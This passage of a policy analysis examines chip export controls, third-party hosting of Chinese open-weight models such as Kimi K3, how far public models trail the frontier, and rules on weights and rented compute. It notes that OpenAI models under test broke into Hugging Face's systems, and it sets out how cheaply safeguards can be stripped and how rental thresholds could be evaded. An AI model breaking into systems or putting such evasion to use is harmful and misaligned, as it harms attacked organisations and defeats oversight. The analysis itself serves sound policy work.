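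The shortage limits how many people in China can use the largest models, slows the answers they get and raises what they pay. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, a private model with 345 million monthly users, began charging some of them in May because of its computing bill, according to headlines in 每日经济新闻's *月之暗面Kimi称算力紧缺* (2026). Ordinary use of smaller models continues on a very large scale.

Chip shortages also limit the Chinese government much less than a start-up. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 agents running K3 need about 3.5 million GB of memory. Horinger's 910C chips have 128 GB each, or 13.4 million GB in total, enough for nearly 400,000 agents if Huawei's software used its chips as efficiently as Nvidia's software uses Nvidia chips. A government willing to take the site away from its other users could run a very large operation there, even though the site has only 7% of the capacity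 of Colossus 2.

### Use outside China

Moonshot AI turned away new subscribers on 19 July, when nobody else could run K3. It published the weights on 27 July, and three days later SemiAnalysis found seven companies selling access to the model. Developers who could not subscribe had other suppliers within eleven days, and Moonshot did not need to install more chips to serve them.

DeepSeek's models show the same thing on a larger scale. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, count at least 16 companies headquartered outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon through its Bedrock service. American hosting companies such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks AI also serve Chinese models, and Nvidia offers businesses resources for running them on its hardware. Most of this hosting depends on American chips,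 because American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres and China cannot make enough for its own companies, let alone for export.

Feldgoise and colleagues worry mainly about competition. The US government wants other countries to adopt both American chips and American models, but exporting the chips gives Chinese models more places to run. This also weakens the claim that chip controls limit the large-scale misuse of public models. Controls on China can reduce how many K3 agents a Chinese company runs, but they don't limit an organisation in Brazil or Germany that rents American chips. The price of the chips and any checks by the supplier do limit such an organisation.

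Demand outside China can also grow quickly. China AI Dispatch reports that DeepSeek's share of the tokens passing through Vercel's AI Gateway, an American service that connects software developers to many models, rose from under 1% to 17% in the month DeepSeek released V4, putting it in third place, ahead of OpenAI. This is only one gateway, and DeepSeek may have served some of those requests itself. But when a public model's developer runs out of capacity, other hosts can serve the model instead.

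Tighter controls may even make it slightly cheaper to run Chinese models abroad. In November 2026, the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. Data centres in Asia then began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) and a related story it links to. The price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though other factors may have contributed. An American hosting company could rent the chips that Moonshot can no longer rent for training and use them to serve Kimi K3.

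### The developer's income and research

A developer may still earn money when other companies host its model. K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if their revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months.

The threshold counts the whole group's revenue, not just its sales of K3. Amazon would therefore need an agreement before selling its first token. A small host with $5 million in revenue would not need one, nor would a bank that ran K3 only for its own staff, because the bank would not be selling access. The terms thus apply to the hosts most likely to compete with Moonshot's own service.

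Suppose a large host charges $15 per million output tokens and pays Moonshot a fifth of that. (The share is an assumption, because the licence leaves it to negotiation.) Moonshot receives $3 per million tokens without using any of its own chips. It would receive $15 if it sold the tokens itself, but it could do so only while it had chips to spare. For a developer whose capacity is full, the $3 is additional income that the chip shortage does not limit.

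Outside hosts also leave the developer with more chips for research, because it does not have to serve everyone who wants the model. This weakens the cycle Heim described, in which a developer with few chips serves fewer customers, earns less and falls further behind. However, the developer may lose the customer relationship and the records of how people use the model to these hosts. More importantly, chip controls restrict what a Chinese company can buy with its licence income.

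So far, the evidence that the shortage slows research comes mostly from anonymous sources and expectations. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. That has not happened, and the sources may have reasons to stress the harm, such as winning more domestic chips or government support.

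Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion weights, in November 2026, but it has fallen behind schedule. One Reuters source blamed the delay partly on American developers' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and expected the new limits on overseas computing to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The delay so far is therefore weak evidence about the effect of chip shortages, and the part due to chips is still a prediction. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the distillation safeguards and chip limits as arriving together, which will make their effects hard to separate.

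In an earlier case, SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that using Huawei chips had directly delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Chinese hardware has since improved, and the Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with one trillion weights on a domestic cluster of 50,000 accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If the claim is true, losing foreign chips would slow Chinese developers but not stop them from training large models.

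Any slowdown in research would also delay the next public model for people in other countries. If Moonshot's release interval doubled, it would publish two major models in two years instead of four. The delay would be shorter if DeepSeek, Alibaba or a developer outside China published an equally capable model in the meantime.

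## How long public models stay behind the frontier

In 2026 the best public models were two to eight months behind the best private ones, depending on the model and the test. Early in the year, models that fit on an ordinary home computer were roughly ten months behind. Chip controls explain only part of these delays, because some companies with plenty of chips keep their strongest models private.

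### From the best private model to the best public one

Researchers usually measure the delay by taking a public model's test score, finding the first private model that scored at least as well, and counting the time between the two. Epoch AI compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best public models since January had been four months behind on average, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The delay had grown slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The technology site Tech Jack Solutions gives the 90% interval for the gap as 7 to 11 points.

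Estimates for a single model are much less certain. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot AI published it in April 2026, five months after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, a private model with a higher score. But Epoch AI's interval for K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had passed 148.4 more than eight months before K2.6 came out, while 159.3 was higher than the score of GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the strongest private models at the time. K2.6 may therefore have been more than eight months behind, or hardly behind at all.

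CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tends to find longer delays. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2, published in June, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 was behind the frontier in July ranged from no delay to about six months. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) cites K3's first place in a test of front-end web programming. One such test is weak evidence of overall ability, and Moonshot AI itself said K3 trailed the best private models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over several years. By that measure,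 K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, counting from the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. *On Kimi K3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, cites a preliminary, unofficial ECI score between those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and puts K3 about six months behind.

Moonshot AI published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after the private Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the delay grows by a day each day until a better public model is released. If nobody had published a better model between K3 and K3.1 Pro, the delay would have grown from 95 to 195 days and averaged almost five months. Measuring the delay only on release day therefore makes public models look closer to the frontier than they are for most of the year.

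| Public model | Ability | Delay | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall | 8 months | CAISI, via Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2, June | Overall | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June | Hacking | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3, July | Overall | 3 months | Raschka |
| Kimi K3, July | Overall | 6 months | thezvi |
| GLM-5.3, August | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
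| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | Overall | 2 months | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, December | Overall | 6 months | Raschka |

Whether the delay is shrinking depends on the measure. AISI found that public models were 6 to 10 months behind on hacking through most of 2025, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a private developer makes an advance and others work out how to copy it. It divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that public models took half as long to catch up in each new one. But progress has also accelerated, and thezvi points out that a month's delay therefore covers more improvement than it used to.

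Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the delay by the length of task a model can complete half the time. It puts public models about 4.4 months behind. The longest tasks that private models manage double in length every 5.5 months, so a delay of 4.4 months means that private models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The length of tasks that public models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If public and private models both kept improving at their current rates, public models would catch up in about 11 months, but this forecast is fragile because a single private release can widen the gap again. Mozilla also campaigns for open-source AI.

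### From a public model to a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Epoch AI's later scores can be used to divide this total delay roughly into two parts.

| Model | ECI score | Released | Memory at 4.25 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, private | 147.3 | 16 April 2025 | |
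| Qwen3-235B, public | 145.8 | 25 July 2025 | 125 GB |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, 35 billion weights | 144.9 | 25 February 2026 | 19 GB |

A public model came close to o3 after about three months, and one small enough for a good gaming graphics card or a laptop with 32 GB of memory did so seven months later. The total delay could be anywhere from about three months to more than a year, because the scores differ slightly and the interval for Qwen 3.5 Flash runs from 141.0 to 151.4. Epoch AI tested the version that Alibaba hosts, and a copy compressed to four bits might do a little worse.

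If the ten-month delay still held in December 2026, a home computer could run a model about as capable as the best private models of February 2026. It would probably do worse on questions that depend on many stored facts.

The extra seven months matter less for owners of expensive desktops. GLM-5.3 was the public model that led Epoch AI's hacking index in October. It has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4.25 bits each, they take up 170 GB, so one Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory could hold the model. Someone who can rent a server doesn't have to wait for a smaller model at all.

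### Why dangerous abilities may lag more or less than test scores

Public tests probably make public models look better than they are. A developer may train a model on similar questions or on the test questions themselves, and many older tests have become too easy to tell good models apart. *How far behind are open models* compares results from 17 benchmarks. Public models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the nine with published questions, and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with unpublished questions.

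CAISI saw the same difference in GLM-5.2, which scored 91.4% on public science questions, while the private Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 60.7% and GPT-5.5 78.0%. A real cyberattack is more like the second test, because the attacker has to complete a long job in an unfamiliar system.

Hacking skill may also be hard to copy from private models that refuse to demonstrate it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. If Moonshot AI trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, and Claude refused to write exploits, K3 would have learned much more from those answers about ordinary programming than about attacks. Nobody outside Moonshot AI has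 confirmed this.

A developer can close such a gap quickly by training for the missing skill. In August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which used the same base model with more reinforcement learning. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that its score on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. CAISI measured a close 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months before GLM-5.3's release. Z.ai may have tested under more favourable conditions than CAISI, and it concedes that GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them deeply. Barry's longer estimate of six to seven months draws on more than this test.

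Test scores can also exaggerate the delay if attackers get more out of a model than testers do. AISI made no special effort to find the best set-up for public models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. In biology, public models are not tested regularly enough to give a reliable estimate of the delay. thezvi reports that K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology. Anthropic's Fable refused most of the questions, so its score is little help in judging how far ahead it is.

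Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the 32-step attack in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts that July, and anyone could download K3 from 27 July, 111 days after the Mythos announcement. Public models will take longer to complete the attack as reliably as the strongest private ones, but one success may be enough for an attacker who can try again.

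### What shortens the delay

#### Efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Moonshot AI says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its training compute as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. This is close to the 2.8-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed from better algorithms. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on faster H100s.

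Epoch AI's estimates of training compute suggest that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute doesn't have to be years behind them. Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as much, and scored only two points higher. Grok 4 took about 86 times as much as K2.5 and scored slightly lower. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and some of K2.5's apparent efficiency may come from distillation.

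Chip controls might slow the search for better methods. Josephson distinguishes improvements that help models of any size from those that help only large ones. Three improvements of the first kind, tested together on a small model, cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50, but only at large scale. A developer without enough chips for large experiments may never notice that such an idea works. The researcher Tom Davidson replies that people may be able to predict the benefit from smaller experiments. A developer can also copy a method that others have tested and published, which is one reason followers need less compute than leaders.

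#### Distillation from private models

A developer that distils a private model can learn only from the text of the model's answers, and has to open accounts to get them. American companies forbid customers to train competing models on those answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was distilling American models. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suspected Z.ai of distilling GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to make GLM-5.2. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. In July, after the launch of K3, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of building an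 internal platform for large-scale distillation, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). The Treasury secretary said sanctions were possible.

Some people close to the industry doubt that distillation explains much of the catching up. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, wrote that it could not account for K3's performance, even though OpenAI is one of the companies making the complaints. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks its effect is overstated, and expects it to matter less as training methods change. thezvi takes a middle position, that distillation clearly helped K3 but was far from the only reason for its performance.

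A rough calculation supports the middle position. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, an assumption on the high side for ordinary chat, they would come to 80 billion tokens:

80 billion ÷ 30 trillion ≈ 0.3%

This is a tiny share of the 30 trillion tokens assumed for K3's training, so distillation cannot replace the main training phase. It can replace much of the compute-intensive trial and error that comes afterwards. In Alibaba's experiment with a small Qwen model, learning from a larger model took a tenth of the chip-hours that reinforcement learning did and worked better. But Alibaba had the larger model's weights, and a company that sees only a model's text output would save less.

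K3 seems to fit this pattern. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that its main training phase left it about eight months behind the frontier, a larger gap than most estimates for the finished model. Later training probably made up some of the difference, though how much of that came from distillation is unknown. If American companies get better at detecting distillation, public models could fall further behind even if chip controls stay the same.

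### What lengthens the delay

The chip shortage lengthens the delay when it postpones a Chinese developer's next training run, as Moonshot AI's staff reportedly expect. But the length of the delay does not measure what chip controls achieve. Amazon can buy as many American chips as it can afford, yet its public model Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier on 1 December 2026, about three times as far as K3.1 Pro had been at release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024. If OpenAI or Anthropic published the weights of its best model, the delay would fall to zero, however few chips China had.

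Decisions not to publish weights can delay public models more than a shortage of chips does. Alibaba offers some of its strongest models, including Qwen3-Max, only through its own service. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Security companies vetted by Z.ai tested the model during that time, and Z.ai then published the weights. Two weeks is short compared with the existing delay, but it came from one developer's decision, without any change in the chip supply.

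Governments could lengthen the delay far more. In July, Uren described reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on new public models, and expected developers to soon stop releasing highly capable ones so often. But Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro in November. A restriction would lengthen the delay only if it covered every developer close to the frontier, since a single exempt developer could make a capable model public.

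### What the time is for

In April 2025 Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued against trying to stop dangerous AI abilities from spreading, because as costs fall, a government would have to police more and more people. She preferred to use the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between the first frontier model with an ability and the point when almost anyone can get it. During that time, society can see from the frontier model what is coming and prepare for it. The idea resembles the critical period of Pilz and colleagues, but Toner emphasizes making society harder to harm, so a longer delay helps her plan only if someone uses it to prepare.

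AISI makes a similar case for hacking, describing the delay as time for defenders who can use the best private models to prepare. Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told organisations to get ready. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, also calls for stronger security rules for power grids and nuclear plants, stricter screening of DNA orders, and common standards for deciding when a model is safe to publish.

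Defenders used the 111 days between Mythos Preview and K3 to look for flaws in widely used open-source software. Anthropic's Glasswing project and OpenAI's Daybreak gave security companies and researchers early access to strong private models for this work. In July the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, disclosed 442 flaws in three days. AI tools probably found them, according to Uren's newsletter, though this has not been confirmed. Firefox's developers had also used early access to fix an unusual number of bugs.

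Finding and fixing a flaw protects users only after they install the new version. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received them. Firefox's source code is public, so an attacker can see a fix there and work out which flaw it repairs. The model built attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Once a public model can do this, protection depends on how quickly the update reaches users after a fix becomes public.

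Some defenders benefit from public models too. When OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, safeguards on private models kept Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

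Papadatos is right about the hospital, so the value of a few months' delay depends on who has to act. A browser maker can find, fix and distribute repairs in that time. A hospital with old equipment may need a budget, a supplier and a night when it can switch its systems off, and a government that wants to make DNA screening compulsory may need a new law. A delay of four to six months helps the hospital and the government mainly if they started preparing before the first private model had the dangerous ability.

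## Whether rules can reach the small amounts of compute that public models need

A hospital that cannot prepare in time would be safer if a rule stopped attackers from running today's public models on eight chips. No American rule is designed to do this. The one rule the United States has written about model weights exempted published models, and the one it has written about rented chips starts to apply at several hundred chips.

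### The American rule on model weights

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added model weights to the list of items that need an American export licence. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered any model whose training, including later fine-tuning, had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. It also covered models that foreign developers had trained on chips made with American technology. The bureau intended to approve most exports of such weights to 18 allied countries and to refuse most others.

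The bureau's rule did not cover published weights because the bureau judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being. With published weights, small research groups could study safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, small companies could build products such as translation apps, and governments could examine the models themselves. The bureau also expected foreign developers to keep publishing stronger models, which would make controls on all but the most advanced models ineffective.

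For a similar reason, the rule exempted private models weaker than the best public one. A spy has little reason to steal weights when better ones are free to download. Each time a stronger public model came out, more private models would have become exempt.

The entry would not have covered Kimi K3 even without the exemption. By the earlier estimate, which leaves out reinforcement learning, K3 took about 1.87 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is less than a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) reports that no known public model had reached that threshold in January 2025.

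Public models also stayed exempt after further training of up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best public model, whichever was higher. The first figure is slightly more than the estimate for K3's whole training run. Cursor's work on Composer 2, at about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, would have been under that limit.

The bureau never enforced any of this. It announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and it formally removed the entry for weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The removal changed nothing for public models, because the entry had never applied to them.

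### The European threshold for modified models

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and protect the model against theft. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, somebody who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one third of the original training compute. For K3 that would be:

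1.87 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is enough to train K3 on another 10 trillion tokens. At 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip and $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $17 million. Most of the modifications described earlier take far less:

| Modification | Share of original training compute | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning K3 on 100 million tokens with LoRA | Two millionths | No |
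| Attempting to restore filtered biology knowledge | 0.055% | No |
| Distilling R1 into an existing 32-billion-parameter model | 0.08% | No |
| Spending $1 million on gpt-oss | About a quarter | No |
| Composer 2 | 300% | Yes |

The guideline therefore leaves out the changes that take little compute but matter most for misuse, above all the removal of safeguards. It also leaves out changes that involve no training, such as compressing a model to fit on a desktop computer, connecting it to hacking tools or letting it reason for much longer.

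A lower compute threshold would not stop criminals, who would not register as providers anyway. It would also turn thousands of small companies into providers just for adapting a model to their own documents. But under the guideline, a law-abiding hobbyist can strip the safeguards from a public model for a few hundred dollars and post the result for everyone, without taking on any of a provider's duties. A test based on the modification's effect, such as whether the model stops refusing dangerous requests, would cover that case better than a test based on compute.

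### The American rule on rented chips

The rule that removed the entry for model weights also tightened the chip controls. Chinese companies could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could legally rent them in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that an American agency had begun mapping these rentals after the release of Kimi K3.

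The result was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau decides on applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts on online shops and social media are exempt.

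Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in American export rules. The threshold applies to the computing power such companies can use at one data centre or several linked ones. Data centres that take on Chinese customers after buying their chips also need a licence. Those that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

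*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes a second new requirement, an export licence for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The US government requires the licence because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. A Brazilian organisation that wants to run K3 may therefore find new chips harder to buy, but it can still rent chips in an American company's data centre.

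#### How many chips the threshold allows

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's published speeds give these totals:

| Chip | Speed | TPP | Chips within 12 million TPP | 64 chips as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
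| H100 | 989 trillion at 16 bits | 15,800 | 760 | 8% |
| B200 | 4,500 trillion at 8 bits | 36,000 | 330 | 19% |
| B300 | 13,500 trillion at 4 bits | 54,000 | 220 | 29% |

Moonshot AI recommends 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, though an eight-chip server is enough to run it. A data centre could rent Chinese companies enough B300s for three 64-chip installations, or for 27 eight-chip servers, without needing a licence.

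By the earlier estimates, 220 B300s could run about 1,800 K3 agents day and night. For training, the threshold is close to the 700 older chips that someone could rent for a month with $1 million. That is enough for a serious attempt at fine-tuning but not for training a frontier model, since 760 H100s would need nearly four years to repeat K3's main training run.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to deny companies the computing power for "training or running of advanced SI models". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI.) The threshold restricts training fairly well but hardly affects running a model, except for companies that want to run thousands of agents or a mass-market service.

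Even those companies may be able to stay below the threshold by renting 200 B300s from each of ten unconnected data centres. Training a frontier model that way would be difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but separate copies of a finished model can run independently. The rule treats data centres as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A company might therefore count as linking them if it distributed its customers' requests through a common system, but probably would not if it assigned each customer to a single data centre.

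Enforcement is another weakness. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the power consumption of the Amazon cluster described earlier, that is about 1.2 million H100s. If the controls let that many through, they are unlikely to stop an order for eight chips.

### Why a speed limit misses memory

A chip's processing speed matters most for training. Running a model for a few users depends more on how much memory the chips have and how fast they can read from it, and total processing performance (TPP) measures neither.

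Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with this difference in mind. The American rules cover every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they have enough processing speed per square millimetre of silicon. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 spread over a large chip, so it falls just outside the rules. Yet it has 96 GB of memory and reads 4 TB a second, while the H100, which computes much faster, has 80 GB and reads 3.35 TB a second.

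The table compares four sets of hardware that can hold K3's 1,560 GB of files. The TPP of the Mac Studios is a rough estimate based on the speed of their graphics processors.

| Hardware | Memory | Combined bandwidth | Combined TPP | Share of the 12 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s | 2,560 GB | 107 TB/s | 506,000 | 4.2% |
| Eight B300s | 2,304 GB | 64 TB/s | 432,000 | 3.6% |
| 24 H20s | 2,304 GB | 96 TB/s | 57,000 | 0.5% |
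| Four Mac Studios with 512 GB each | 2,048 GB | 3.3 TB/s | 3,600 | 0.03% |

The 24 H20s have the same amount of memory as the eight B300s and 1.5 times the bandwidth, but less than a seventh of the TPP. They would be slower at processing long inputs, which takes more arithmetic, and would lose time exchanging results. These drawbacks are tolerable for someone who wants a few copies of K3. The November rule would not count the H20s, because it applies only to chips on the control list.

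The US government tried to close this gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips. A few months later the government agreed to grant licences. The AI Diffusion Rule had also given memory a small role. According to King & Spalding, officials reviewing certain exports were to consider whether a chip's memory bandwidth exceeded 1,000 GB a second. The H20 has four times that bandwidth, and a Mac Studio is slightly below the threshold.

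A rule based on bandwidth can therefore separate data-centre chips from desktop computers, but the desktops still run public models. A rule based on memory size would have to cover the ordinary servers that companies use for large databases, many of which have more than a terabyte of memory, and it would still miss the laptop program that reads K3's experts from a solid-state drive.

### The case for moving the control elsewhere

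In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". He opens with the example of the June 2026 order on Anthropic's two strongest models. Anthropic could obey the order by switching the models off, but Moonshot AI cannot switch off the copies of K3 that other people hold.

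A chokepoint is useful when few organisations control it, the law can reach them, and an attacker cannot easily avoid them. Small purchases of chips meet none of these conditions. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 alone would fill about 740,000 eight-chip servers. An inspector would have to find the one server running an attack among all those used for work such as customer service and drug research.

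Other points in the chain involve far fewer parties. Before publication, a single developer holds the weights. Even afterwards, only a handful of companies sold access to K3 in its first days. An attacker who wants to make a virus needs DNA, and relatively few companies make it to order. A browser maker can protect hundreds of millions of people with one update. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly says that the debate overstates the long-term importance of compute controls.

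This is a strong argument against expecting chip rules to stop small-scale misuse. It is a weaker argument for dropping the rules, because none of these chokepoints limits how many agents a state can run in its own data centres. Each chokepoint also has gaps in whom it would stop.

#### Review before publication

A government could require developers to have a capable model tested before they publish its weights. Testers would fine-tune the model as an attacker would, measure what it can then do in biology and hacking, and compare the results with those of models already public. The government could then allow publication, delay it until defenders have prepared, or forbid it.

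Unlike any later measure, review happens while somebody can still withhold the file. It can also cost little compared with training. At the same chip prices as before, K3's main training run would cost about $52 million, and a test with the $1 million budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker would add about 2%.

The main gap in an American review is jurisdiction, because it would not bind the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which publish some of the strongest public models. It could delay an American model such as Amazon's Ergo, but K3.1 Pro was already ahead of Ergo. Review could protect people from the strongest public models only if China required it too.

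Testers can also miss things. Z.ai let security companies examine GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August before it published the weights. In October, Epoch AI reported that the model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks. Either the testing did not reveal this ability or it did not change Z.ai's decision to publish. Reviewing a model before release also does not prevent leaks, and nobody can recall published weights if someone later finds a dangerous use for them.

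Withholding a model can hurt defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack when the safeguards on private models got in the way, which it couldn't have done if a reviewer had withheld GLM-5.2. Reviewers may also be too cautious, because people will blame them for a harmful release but seldom for withholding a useful model.

There was a political fight in the summer of 2026 over how strict a review should be. Some US officials suggested restricting Chinese public models in retaliation for alleged distillation. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. In his essay for Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea. But he thinks the signatories' campaign went too far, because rejecting a ban doesn't justify exempting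 public models from risk requirements. He wants to require developers to reduce likely and foreseeable risks to an acceptable level before release.

An article in Just Security also rejects a blanket rule and recommends judging each model separately. It argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads the weights, which would destroy open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

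The signatories have an obvious interest, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that host public models, Microsoft hosts models, and Meta has published its own. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells access to private models that compete with free ones. Its *2028* essay calls for closing the gaps in the chip controls and acting against distillation. These measures would delay the next strong public model from China, and Anthropic's case for them does not depend on controlling people who already have a copy of K3.

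#### Identity checks by hosting companies

Regulators could require hosting companies to establish who their customers are, as banks do. Some American rules already include similar checks. Under licence conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026, a Chinese buyer of certain Nvidia chips must screen its customers to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Under the November rule, data centres are expected to find out whether a customer has Chinese owners. But these checks cover nationality and ownership, so a fraudster from a permitted country would pass them.

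A duty aimed at misuse would have to cover customers who rent very little compute. By the earlier estimate, a public model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra might need only one eight-chip server for less than a day to break into a network. The host would have to check the customer before the rental began, because a monthly report would arrive weeks after the attack.

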